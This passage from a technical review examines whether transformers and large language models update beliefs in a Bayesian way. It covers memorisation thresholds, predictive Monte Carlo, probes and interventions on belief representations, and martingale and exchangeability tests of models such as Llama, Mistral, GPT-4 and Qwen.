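N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss on the training tasks is than the generalising predictor's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the memorising and generalising predictors. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated these complexities by compressing each predictor's code and data and taking the size of the smallest file. The memorising predictor must store every task, so its file grows with the number of tasks.

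Only α, β and γ are fitted to the networks' outputs. With these values, the formula accounted for the outputs of networks across 11 training runs, including combinations of training length and task count not used in the fit. Averaged over many such sets of runs, R² was 0.97 for regression, the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns, and the agreement was 0.92 for classification.

Setting η to zero gives the time at which a network switches from generalising to memorising:

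N* = [log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

If α is 0.5, for example, doubling the fraction in brackets quadruples the time. In the urn experiments, the switching time grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted, though the last two switches came later than predicted. When the two predictors are nearly identical, ΔL is close to zero and the switch may not happen in any practical training time.

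The threshold may depend partly on how long a network is trained. Wurgaft and colleagues found that, even with many urns, networks moved slowly towards the memorising predictor, whereas Raventós and colleagues had reported movement only towards the generalising one. The two groups used different tasks and training schedules, so the disagreement is unresolved.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe training as Bayesian updating between the two predictors. Under Bayes' rule the evidence would grow in proportion to N, but in their formula it grows more slowly, as N^(1−α). They derive the slowdown from the way loss usually falls during neural-network training. Their account therefore describes a learner with built-in limits, and its accuracy doesn't show that gradient descent follows Bayes' rule exactly. They also tested it only on prompts from the training tasks.

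### Recovering a prior from generated sequences

All these comparisons use predictions, and different posteriors can give the same prediction. Aswadi and colleagues get around this with predictive Monte Carlo, which uses sequences that the network generates itself. For a transformer trained on coins of every bias, the method works as follows:

1. Give the network a prompt, such as 32 tosses with 5 heads.
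2. Draw the next toss at random, using the network's predicted probability, and add it to the sequence. Repeat this for 450 tosses, with a new prediction each time.
3. Calculate the share of heads in the whole sequence, including the prompt. This is one draw of the coin's bias.
4. Start again from the same prompt and collect 1,000 draws.

The correct posterior here is Beta(6,28), and the 1,000 draws closely followed it. Starting from an empty prompt gives draws from the network's implied prior, and these closely followed the uniform prior used in training.

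The generated tosses contain no new information about a real coin. But each prediction depends on the tosses before it, so early heads make later heads more likely, and different sequences settle at different shares of heads. De Finetti's theorem explains this behavior. If the probability of an endless sequence of tosses does not depend on their order, the sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a bias from a prior and then tossed a coin with that bias, and the long-run share of heads equals the bias.

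After seeing one head, a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and a forecaster certain that the bias is 2/3 both give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If each then generates long runs of flips by sampling from its own predictions, the fraction of heads settles near 2/3 in all the certain forecaster's runs, but can settle anywhere between 0 and 1 in the Bayesian's. It settles below one half in a quarter of the Bayesian's runs, because the posterior after one head is Beta(2,1).

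Aswadi and colleagues give a similar example for regression with two coefficients. After the inputs (1, 1) produce an output of 1, a Gaussian prior and a prior that favours coefficients of zero both give a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5). For the inputs (1, −1), both therefore predict 0 on average. But the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the other, so comparing average predictions would not reveal the difference.

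A network trained on squared error outputs a single number, which is not enough to generate random sequences. Aswadi and colleagues therefore divided the regression outputs into 256 bins and trained with cross-entropy. They then fitted each generated sequence by least squares to get one set of coefficients. The latent quantity is the share of each colour for urns and the table of transition frequencies for Markov chains.

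| | Regression | Urns | Markov chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks in the detailed comparison | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Implied prior | Memorising | Memorising | Memorising |
| Implied posterior, familiar task | Memorising | Memorising | Memorising, looser match |
| Implied posterior, new task | Neither | Memorising | Memorising, looser match |
| Training tasks in the test for transient generalisation | 32 | 32 | 8 |

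In all three settings, the implied posterior moved from the memorising posterior towards the generalising posterior as the number of tasks grew. The implied posteriors also showed transient generalisation at the task counts in the last row. For urns, the change with the number of tasks appeared in the implied posteriors but not in the predictions after 16 draws. Aswadi and colleagues trained one network for each task count, so they cannot say how much the results vary between training runs.

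They attribute the looser match on Markov chains to the 90 free numbers in each transition table and the network's small size. Their estimation method may also contribute, because it adds one to every transition count. The 400 generated steps visit each of the ten states about 40 times, so the ten extra counts in each row pull its probabilities roughly a fifth of the way towards equal.

For coins, urns and regression, the method works if the network's probabilities for whole sequences do not depend on order. For Markov chains, these probabilities may depend only on the first state and the transition counts, and every state must keep recurring. Weaker conditions are also enough for coins, urns and regression, including the martingale property, which means that predictions do not change on average when a model conditions on data it has generated. Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of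 these conditions for their networks. They argue that a match with a known posterior is enough reason to trust the draws. This argument does not apply to regression prompts from new tasks, where the draws match neither posterior.

### Non-Bayesian, or Bayesian under a simpler prior?

Raventós and colleagues call generalisation above the threshold non-Bayesian, while Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it can be Bayesian under different assumptions. They agree on most of the facts: the network misses the Bayesian optimum for its training distribution, and ridge regression is exactly Bayesian under a Gaussian prior. Calling the network Bayesian under different assumptions is useful only if it helps predict something. By de Finetti's theorem, any order-independent predictions for endless sequences match some prior, so anyone who can choose the prior afterwards can call all such predictions Bayesian.

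One remedy is to fix the prior in advance and test it on data not used to choose it. Wurgaft and colleagues partly do this by fitting three numbers on some training runs and predicting others. The Laplace experiment is also useful evidence, because changing the family of tasks changed the network's predictions as the generalising prior requires.

Networks near the point of switching between memorising and generalising provide a harder test. A Bayesian who is unsure whether the tasks come from a finite set or a wider family would use the prompt to decide. Suppose a network gives equal weight to the memorising and generalising priors for coins and sees 60 heads in 100 tosses. The tosses favour the generalising prior by about 8,500 to 1, so the network should predict heads with probability 0.60. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula keeps the weights fixed within a prompt and gives 0.70. A fixed average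 of this kind isn't Bayesian under any prior over the coin's bias, since it gives head-head-tail a slightly higher probability than head-tail-head, and any such prior would give them the same probability.

The existing evidence leans towards fixed weights, because Park and colleagues could predict performance on new chains with weights fitted on familiar ones. But they compared average performance, which could hide adjustments within individual prompts. Dalal and colleagues' rotation experiments show that a transformer can learn to weigh two kinds of rule against each other as evidence arrives. However, they trained the transformer on both kinds, whereas training here includes only the finite set of tasks.

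Predictive Monte Carlo can test whether a network updates by Bayes' rule without choosing between the two priors beforehand. The empty prompt gives the network's implied prior, Bayes' rule gives the posterior it ought to have after any prompt, and the method recovers the posterior it actually implies. The regression network with eight training tasks seems to fail this test on new tasks, because its posterior did not follow from its implied prior, which was the memorising one. This isn't conclusive, because a little prior probability outside the eight tasks could go unnoticed in 3,000 draws and still dominate the posterior once a prompt has ruled out all eight. Alternatively, the network's predictions may depend on the order of the examples, in which case no prior over the coefficients can reproduce them exactly. Shuffling the examples in a prompt would be an easy way to check for this, since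 under any such prior the prediction for the next input should stay the same.

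## Probes and interventions: beliefs inside the network

Researchers can't tell from a network's outputs alone how it produced them, even when the outputs match Bayes' rule. They therefore also look for the posterior in the network's activations, the numbers that its layers produce as they process an input.

The most common tool is a linear probe, which estimates some quantity from the network's activations a using the formula Wa + c. Researchers fit W and c by regression. If the probe also works on inputs left out of the regression, the activations contain information about that quantity in an accessible form.

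Decoding the posterior mean from a network's activations is weak evidence that the network reasons with a belief. If the prior on a coin's bias is uniform, the posterior mean after one head is 2/3, which is also the predicted probability of heads on the next toss. A probe that recovers the posterior mean may therefore only be detecting the prediction the network was trained to make. Decoding something that the prediction leaves out, such as the number of tosses, partly answers this objection, but the network might still encode that number without using it.

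An ablation removes part of the network, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the network performs. This can show that the network needs the part, but not what the part represents, since later layers also perform badly when their inputs are unlike any they received in training.

In an intervention, in the narrower sense, researchers set a representation to a chosen value and then run the rest of the network. If they changed the represented evidence from one head in one toss to seven heads in ten, the network's forecast of heads after one more head should fall from 0.75 to 0.69. A drop of about that size would be good evidence that the network uses the representation as a belief.

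### The geometry of belief states

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences generated by hidden Markov models. The residual stream is the list of numbers that a transformer holds at each position in its input, and each layer updates this list by adding its output.

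The first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's own symbol with probability 0.85 and each other symbol with probability 0.075. A belief about the state consists of three probabilities that add to one, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state.

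The belief starts at the centre of the triangle. If the first symbol is A, the belief moves to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second A would then move it to (0.975, 0.013, 0.013), while a B would move it to (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Each symbol maps the whole triangle to a distorted copy inside it, and after many symbols the possible beliefs form a fractal.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the 64 numbers in the final residual stream, and the probe's estimates reproduced the fractal. A probe fitted to 20 percent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 percent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the probe placed every input near the centre, so the regression could not have produced the fractal from arbitrary activations.

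Mess3 can't answer the by-product objection, however. The probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the belief completely, and any network that predicts Mess3 well must contain the information. (Its linear form is less inevitable, because the output layer works with logarithms of probabilities.)

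In the second process, Random-Random-XOR, different beliefs can lead to the same next-bit prediction. The process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new group is about to start gives the next bit even odds, and so does one who knows that the group's first bit was 0. Once the next bit appears, though, only the second observer can predict the one after it. An ideal observer of this process passes through 36 belief states, many of which share a next-bit prediction.

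Shai and colleagues measured the distances between pairs of states in the probe's output. Distances between the correct beliefs explained most of the variation in these measurements (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-bit predictions explained much less (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept information beyond its next-bit prediction. No single layer held the whole arrangement of beliefs, so the probe needed the residual streams of all the layers together.

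Keeping this information can help a network during training, because training also scores its later predictions. For recurrent networks, a theorem implies that the best possible predictor must keep all information relevant to future predictions. For transformers this is only a hypothesis, because later positions can attend to earlier symbols.

Accurate prediction doesn't require the linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-picked weights that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly without it. Training therefore produced an arrangement that the task didn't require, and a failed linear probe would not prove that a network has no beliefs. Shai and colleagues also say that they did not test whether their networks use the decoded beliefs for Bayesian updating.

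### How attention constrains the update

Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, and each update starts from the result of the last. An attention layer instead collects contributions from all earlier positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what a belief update looks like under this restriction. For the hidden state S at position d, after symbols z₁ to z_d, the constrained belief is

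P(S_d) + Σₛ [P(S_d | zₛ) − P(S_d)]

Each symbol contributes the correction that would be right if it were the only symbol seen. With the Mess3 settings above, the formula gives these values.

| Symbols | Exact belief | Constrained belief |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 | 0.85, 0.075, 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975, 0.013, 0.013 | 1.29, −0.14, −0.14 |
| A, then B | 0.355, 0.593, 0.052 | 0.51, 0.63, −0.14 |

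The separate corrections overshoot because the second A should count for less once the first has made its state likely. The results also aren't valid probabilities, so the network needs another step to turn them into beliefs.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both steps in single-layer transformers trained on Mess3. After attention, the residual stream formed a fractal that differed from the correct one. After the next component, a small feed-forward network (MLP), it closely matched the correct fractal. The attention weights depended almost entirely on how far back a symbol was, rather than which symbol it was. In one network, each step back multiplied the weights by about 0.55, as the theory predicted. The vectors that attention added up pointed towards the three corners of a triangle, one for each symbol.

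This result is harder to dismiss as a by-product than a decoded belief, because the theory also predicted a specific wrong intermediate answer. In a single-layer transformer, earlier symbols can affect the prediction only through the attention output, so the network has to use that output. But the evidence is still a match between predicted and measured structure, and it doesn't include a test of what happens when someone changes the belief.

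### Keys, heads and clusters in small networks

Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks they had trained on bijections and hidden Markov models. They propose that the first layer of a transformer sets up a separate direction for each hypothesis, the middle layers rule hypotheses out, and the last layers represent the remaining uncertainty more precisely.

Their evidence for the first stage is that the first layer's key vectors are nearly orthogonal (at right angles to one another). In the bijection network, the average absolute cosine between keys was 0.052, compared with a reported 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But the average for random vectors in d dimensions is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.058 for d = 192. In the hidden-Markov network, which has 256 dimensions, the measured average was 0.061 and the formula gives 0.050, so those keys would be slightly less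 orthogonal than random ones. If the keys came from a single attention head, which has fewer dimensions, the random average would be higher and the comparison more favorable. As reported, the result is weak evidence that training separated the hypotheses.

The ablation results are clearer. Removing one head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other, while many heads in later layers were partly redundant. Removing any whole layer raised the entropy error more than tenfold. The network evidently needs that head and every layer, but the ablations don't show that the head represents hypotheses.

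For the last stage, Agarwal and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. After 150,000 training steps, the bijection network's attention outputs lay along a smooth curve ordered by posterior entropy. At 100,000 steps, the low-entropy end of the curve was still bunched together. As that end spread out, predictions late in the sequence improved, although the attention patterns hardly changed.

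The by-product objection applies strongly to this curve. On a new input, the correct entropy depends only on how many pairs have come before, so a curve ordered by entropy is also ordered by position, which a transformer receives as part of its input.

The hidden-Markov task is better in this respect because its entropy depends on which symbols appeared. Mamba's final layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and the model's confidence varied within each cluster. A linear probe for the posterior entropy had an R² of 0.40 in Mamba and 0.004 in the LSTM, which had failed the task. Mamba's predictions were quite accurate, so most of what the probe missed was probably encoded nonlinearly. Agarwal and colleagues leave unclear whether training used the hidden states as labels. If it did, the five clusters may simply be the class prototypes of a five-way classifier.

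### Production language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, looked for the same structures in language models trained on ordinary text, including Pythia, Phi-2, Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models. They report that in nearly all of these models, the value vectors vary along a few dimensions and are ordered by entropy, and the key vectors are nearly orthogonal. They also report that attention narrows from layer to layer in some of the models.

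The claim about keys has the same problem. For Pythia-410M, whose keys are compared in 1,024 dimensions, the measured values were 0.11 to 0.13, while the formula for random vectors gives 0.025. The trained keys look more orthogonal only when compared with those of untrained networks, for which the reported values are 0.35 to 0.45.

Support for the claim about values also varies from model to model. The researchers expected prompts from a single subject to bring the values closer to one line. In Llama-3.2-1B, the two main directions accounted for 51 percent of the variation on mixed prompts and 74 percent on mathematics prompts. In Phi-2, the share rose only from 61 to 64 percent. For Pythia-410M, they report the main direction's share on mixed prompts as 80 percent in one place and 12 to 25 percent in another.

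Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the representations change with the evidence by giving the models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a word to classify. They calculated an exact answer, assuming a uniform prior on the share of positive words and labels that are 90 percent reliable. They then compared this answer's entropy with the model's own entropy and with the model's position along the main direction of its last-layer values or hidden states.

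| Model | Narrowing of attention, first to last layer | Entropy error (bits) | Correlation of main direction with exact entropy (size only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 86% | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 31% | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 82% | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5% | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The entropy errors are large relative to the range of possible values. If the exact entropy refers to whether the next word is positive, it always lies between 0.51 and 1 bit in this task, so a fixed guess of 0.75 bits would never be off by more than 0.25 bits. Four of the five models had a larger average error than that.

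The correlations are more impressive, but exact entropy tends to fall as the number of examples rises, so the main direction might only track prompt length. Agarwal and colleagues tried to rule this out by shuffling the labels among the examples, and the movement largely disappeared. They say that shuffling removes the evidence, but their exact calculation uses only the number of positive and negative labels. Shuffling leaves those counts unchanged, so a model that followed the calculation should have moved just as before. The control suggests that the models respond to more than prompt length, but also that they respond to which word has which label, and the posterior doesn't depend on that pairing.

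DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, is the exception among these models. Its main direction followed neither the exact entropy nor the number of examples, and its attention did not narrow. Attention narrowed by 51 percent in an earlier DeepSeek model with standard attention, so Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of narrowing to the newer model's design.

Agarwal and colleagues also removed the direction most closely associated with entropy from the values at five layers of Pythia-410M at once. The correlation between that direction and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the agreement between the model's predictions and the exact answers changed by less than 1 percent. Removing random directions slightly improved the agreement. They conclude that the direction is a "representational trace" of inference and does not carry it out.

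The fall in correlation proves little, since removing a direction leaves almost nothing along it to correlate with. The unchanged behaviour suggests that this direction was a by-product. However, the model could have represented its uncertainty elsewhere, and a direction with a correlation of 0.27 captured only a small part of it to begin with. Removing, isolating or shifting the direction at a single layer also had only modest effects on behaviour.

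### An inference withheld from training

A researcher can account for nearly every path from input to output in a much smaller network. In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each and tested them on an inference they had left out of training.

Their data come from three contexts, each with its own six tokens. A context has one cause and two effects, all of which are either plus or minus. The cause is equally likely to be either, and each effect independently copies it with probability p, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. Three tokens, one for each variable, appear in random order before a separator marks the next group. If the effects come first, a Bayesian should give the cause these probabilities of being plus:

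| p | After one plus | After two pluses | After a plus and a minus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

In log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of plus to that of minus), the rule adds λ = log(p/(1 − p)) for each plus and subtracts λ for each minus.

For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke withheld the inference from two effects to the cause in one of three contexts, and they trained 15 networks for each choice of context. When both effects came first in that context, the researchers left the cause out of the loss and prevented later positions from attending to it. The network still learned from every other order in that context, and it learned the complete inference in the other two.

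The networks extended the inference to the withheld case, but less accurately. Their KL divergence from the exact answer on this case was about ten times the average over all positions, though still far below a random baseline's. The percentage of correct answers would understate this gap, because a network that gives too little weight to two agreeing effects still assigns the highest probability to the right value of the cause.

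Mohammadpour and Franke checked each network every ten training steps, for up to 20,000 steps, and kept the version closest to the exact Bayesian predictions. This selection may have helped, and it isn't possible in ordinary training because nobody knows the posterior for ordinary data.

The predictions also matched the structure of the data, in which the remaining effect should depend only on the cause once the cause and one effect have appeared. Flipping the first effect changed the predictions by no more than the networks' usual error, while flipping the cause moved 0.56 of the probability on average, close to the correct 0.60.

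### How the networks add up evidence

Mohammadpour and Franke traced the calculation through the network. The token vectors have the same layout in every context, including the one with the withheld inference. One part of each vector marks the variable and another marks plus or minus. Plus and minus are farther apart in contexts with a larger p, where each effect is stronger evidence.

Mohammadpour and Franke found that only one of each network's two attention layers contributes usefully to its predictions. They used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run into another and measures how much of the difference in predictions carries over. The useful layer attends to tokens based only on their position and, together with the path that bypasses it, roughly averages the two tokens seen so far.

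The average contains a direction that indicates which value of the cause the evidence favours, which Mohammadpour and Franke call a belief coordinate. Two pluses average to a plus, and a plus and a minus cancel. But one plus gives the same average as two, so the coordinate takes only three values, while the exact log-odds take five (0, ±λ and ±2λ).

The missing doubling comes mostly from the final LayerNorm, a standard step that divides the activations by their spread. Averaging two different variables shrinks the part of the vector that marks the variable, while the belief coordinate stays the same. For example, if the three variable markers have length 1 and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, the average of any two has length 1/2. With a belief coordinate of 0.3, the total length is √(1 + 0.09) = 1.04 after one effect and √(0.25 + 0.09) = 0.58 after two that agree. Dividing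 by the length makes the belief 1.8 times larger in the second case, and this factor approaches the required 2 as the belief coordinate gets smaller.

This arrangement works especially well for two effects. With three effects and a cause, four evenly spaced markers would amplify two agreeing effects by a factor of at most 1.73, rather than 2. Training might find a different solution in that case.

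The same mechanism also explains the errors in the withheld case. After one effect, the log-odds in that context matched λ. After two agreeing effects, they fell short of 2λ, because the spread shrank by only 67 percent as much as in the fully trained contexts. For example, if the amplification were 1.5 instead of 2 in a context with p = 0.8, the network would give the cause a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.94. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between components.

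### Moving the belief

To test whether the belief coordinate works as a belief, Mohammadpour and Franke added different amounts to it after the working attention layer and let the network finish. A belief about the cause should affect two predictions together. If the cause is now more likely to be plus, an effect that hasn't appeared yet should also be more likely to be plus, by an amount that depends on p:

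2P(effect is plus) − 1 = (2p − 1) × [2P(cause is plus) − 1]

With p = 0.8, raising the cause's probability from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise the effect's from 0.5 to 0.68. The networks' predictions for the cause and the missing effect followed this relation across the whole range of changes, most closely when p was large. Adding one unit of belief changed the cause's log-odds by slightly less than λ after one effect and by more after two. The ratio between these two changes closely matched the amplification from LayerNorm, including in the withheld case.

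This result answers the by-product objection more directly than any of the probes, because changing a trace that the network ignored would have left both predictions unchanged. However, the intervention tested the two predictions together only on sequences with one effect, which training included in every context. The withheld inference comes after two effects, when only the cause is left to predict, so there the intervention could test only how much that prediction changed.

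The cause also appears as a token in every group, so training gave the networks direct feedback on its value in most orders. Mohammadpour and Franke suggest that future experiments use causes that never appear in the data. They also say that their results don't transfer directly to large models, where the one comparable intervention, on Pythia-410M, left behaviour almost unchanged.

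## Tests of coherence on large language models

No one knows the correct posterior for ordinary text. Even for coin flips, a language model's odd prediction may come from an unusual prior rather than a failure to follow Bayes' rule. Researchers therefore test for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have, whatever its prior. Failing any of these tests shows that a model isn't Bayesian about that kind of data, but passing them all doesn't prove that it is.

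### Order and averages

One such property is exchangeability, which means that the probability of a sequence depends on how often each outcome occurs but not on the order. For example, someone with a uniform prior on a coin's bias gives both head-head-tail (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) and head-tail-head (1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2) a probability of 1/12.

By de Finetti's theorem, an endless exchangeable sequence of tosses behaves like tosses of a coin whose bias θ came from some prior π. The probability of the first n tosses is then

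p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ π(θ) dθ

where h is the number of heads. A predictor therefore behaves like a Bayesian with some prior over the bias exactly when order makes no difference to the probabilities it gives to sequences.

Exchangeability implies the weaker martingale property, under which a model's predictions stay the same on average when it conditions on data it generated itself. Suppose a Bayesian with a uniform prior on a coin's chance of heads has seen one head and simulates the next toss using her forecast, a 2/3 chance of heads. With probability 2/3 the simulated toss is a head and her forecast rises to 3/4, and with probability 1/3 it is a tail and her forecast falls to 1/2. Her average forecast is still 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

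Now suppose that a language model also predicts 2/3 after one head, but moves to 0.85 after an invented head and to 1/2 after an invented tail. Its average forecast rises to 0.73, although the invented flips give it no information about the coin. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call this an introspective hallucination. They imagine a company that has results for half of the patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest before deciding whether to stop early. If the martingale property fails, the forecast for patient 51 differs from the forecast for patient 100, although nothing distinguishes the two patients.

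A predictor can have the martingale property without being exchangeable. For example, a forecaster might start with a count of one for heads and one for tails, halve both counts before adding each new toss, and predict heads in proportion to the counts. If she draws a toss from her own forecast and updates on it, her forecast stays the same on average. But she gives tail-head-head a probability of 0.078 and head-head-tail only 0.047, because recent tosses count for more. No prior over the coin's bias can reproduce her forecasts, since any such prior would give the two sequences the same probability.

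### Falck's three experiments

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral, each with 7 billion weights, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. All of these models predate 2025. They used three kinds of artificial data:

- tosses of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- records of patients, half of whom have a fever, in which the disease affects 70 percent of those with a fever and 30 percent of the others

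In the coin and bell-curve experiments, Falck and colleagues told the model in the prompt that the observations were independent and came from one fixed distribution, then listed between 20 and 100 of them. They had the model continue the list 200 times for each setting. Predictive Monte Carlo uses generated sequences in the same way.

They computed two statistics from the continuations. For coins, the first is the share of heads in the first half of a continuation minus the share in the second half, averaged over continuations. Its expected value is zero if the martingale property holds.

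The second statistic averages (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₊ₖ) × zᵢ, where zᵢ is 1 if generated toss i is a head and 0 if it is a tail. It compares how strongly a toss is related to the next toss with how strongly it is related to the toss k steps later. A Bayesian gives heads on both tosses 1 and 2 the same probability as heads on both tosses 1 and 10. A model that tends to repeat its latest toss would fail this test even if its overall share of heads stayed constant.

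Neither statistic is exactly zero in a finite sample, so Falck and colleagues ran the same procedure 300 times with a true Bayesian predictor and recorded the range of results. The choice of prior hardly affected that range. After 50 tosses, even a prior strongly biased towards tails shifted it by only about 0.0001.

When the models had seen 50 tosses and generated 25 more, most stayed within the Bayesian range. GPT-4 was the main exception, and the smaller GPT-3 model also did poorly. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100 tosses instead of 25. Falck and colleagues also had Llama 2 and Mistral continue lists of 100 tosses for another 1,000, and the share of heads kept drifting upwards.

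Long continuations are a severe test because they give a model more chances to lose track of the task. If the chance is 1 percent at each toss, the model will lose track in 22 percent of 25-toss continuations and 63 percent of 100-toss continuations. Falck and colleagues discarded outlying continuations for this reason and gave most weight to the short ones. The drift over 1,000 tosses may therefore reflect occasional lapses as well as faulty updating.

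The other two experiments produced violations even on short continuations. With a bell curve centred on −1, every model tested except GPT-3.5 failed. But GPT-3.5 could not have been following the correct Bayesian calculation either. A Bayesian who knows the variance is 1 but is unsure of the mean must make predictions with a variance above 1, and the numbers GPT-3.5 generated had a variance of 0.71. On the patient records, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell outside the Bayesian range.

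GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worst overall and were the only models that had gone through instruction tuning, a form of post-training. This fits the finding that post-training can harm calibration. But the comparison is weak for GPT-4 because its interface marked user input and model output differently. Falck and colleagues had to request each toss separately and paste it back into the prompt.

### How fast uncertainty shrinks

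A Bayesian also becomes more certain about the coin at a predictable rate. To measure this, Falck and colleagues computed how widely the share of heads varied across continuations, each half as long as the list of observed tosses. For a Bayesian who has seen equal numbers of heads and tails, the standard deviation of this share falls from about 0.19 after 20 observed tosses to 0.09 after 100, roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

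The spread shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate without matching it. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when it had seen only a few tosses. A strong prior near the true bias could explain that overconfidence, but it would also keep the spread narrow later, when GPT-3.5's was too wide. Falck and colleagues conclude that no reasonable prior accounts for both results.

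The forecaster who halves her counts passes both martingale tests, which check averages, but she would fail this test of how fast uncertainty shrinks. Old tosses count for less and less in her forecasts, so she is hardly more certain after a hundred tosses than after twenty.

### Is exchangeability the wrong demand?

Falck and colleagues say their results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. One reply is that order matters in text, so there is no reason to expect a model trained on text to treat a list as exchangeable.

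A language model generates one token at a time, and its successive predictions always multiply into a single probability for each whole sequence, so in that sense they can't contradict one another. A failed martingale test on coin tosses shows only that the model treats later tosses as distributed differently from earlier ones. A Bayesian who suspected that wear was gradually biasing the coin towards heads would also fail the test.

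The prompts stated that the tosses were independent, and a Bayesian who believed them would have ignored the order of the tosses. But a model might reasonably assign some probability to the statement being false, or to the list turning into something else. Falck and colleagues found some evidence that the training data caused the failures. After they fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 model on 10,000 sequences of coin tosses, it came closer to satisfying the martingale property but still failed some of the tests.

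With this reply, one can still hold that language models perform Bayesian inference over the many processes that might have produced a text, but not that a model shown a list of coin tosses infers the coin's bias as a statistician would. The broader claim is also much harder to test, because any drift is compatible with some prior over processes that change.

### Positional encoding

Another reply is that the order dependence comes from the architecture. Transformers normally receive a positional encoding, which marks each token's place in the input, so two orderings of the same tosses are different inputs. Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, argue that predictions can depend on order for this reason and still be close to Bayesian when averaged over orderings.

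The theory in the first version has serious problems. It treats the martingale property as equivalent to ignoring order, but the forecaster who halves her counts is a counterexample. Its central formula also has the wrong sign. In the formula, knowing the ordering increases a sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the sequence, by the amount of information that the sequence and the ordering share. But extra information can't lengthen the shortest program by more than a small constant.

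A later revision drops the claim of a full reconciliation and measures how much order sensitivity worsens predictions. Suppose a coin has a bias of 0.7 and a model predicts 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the order of the same tosses in the prompt. Averaging the two forecasts gives the correct 0.7, while using only one ordering increases log loss by 0.036 bits per toss, averaged over the two orderings.

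Chlon and colleagues tested how position affects Qwen2.5-7B by changing only the position numbers it received. They used two tasks, one in which the order of the examples was irrelevant and one in which the first example determined the right answer.

| Position numbers | Order irrelevant: variance across orderings | Order irrelevant: loss | First example matters: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0051 | 0.616 | 0.124 |
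| Restarted in each example | 0.0002 | 0.636 | 0.660 |
| Random offset for each example | 0.0053 | 0.683 | 0.379 |

Restarting the position numbers removed about 95 percent of the variance in the task where order was irrelevant, so position accounts for most of the effect. The same change ruined performance on the other task. A general-purpose model needs information about order, but it can't always detect when order is irrelevant.

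But positional encoding doesn't explain the size of the effect. Chlon and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on coin tosses alone, with four kinds of positional encoding. The variance across orderings was between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶, thousands of times smaller than in Qwen. These networks could have used position but learned to make almost no use of it, because order never mattered in their training data. A fifth network had no positional encoding, which guaranteed that it would show no order effect. So positional encoding makes order effects possible, but training on text is the more likely reason they are large.

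Qwen2.5-7B's predictions for coin-like data, averaged over orderings, were close to those of a Bayesian with a Beta(½,½) prior, who predicts heads with probability (heads + ½)/(tosses + 1). The KL divergence between the two was 0.011 bits after four examples and 0.002 bits after 256. With four possible symbols, it was 0.116 bits after four examples and 0.005 bits after 256.

Chlon and colleagues checked whether a non-Bayesian rule would fit better than the reference. Repeating the observed frequencies fitted worse, but that rule is easy to beat on short lists because, after four tosses, it gave a possible outcome zero probability in about half of the cases. Laplace's rule fitted about as well as the reference. Both are Bayesian under some prior, though a model could follow either just by counting.

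Regression is a more demanding test because the uncertainty in a Bayesian prediction depends on the new input. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were closer to the full Bayesian prediction than to a least-squares fit in 86 to 95 percent of cases. But their divergence from the Bayesian prediction was still large, at 0.77 bits after four examples and 0.47 bits after sixteen.

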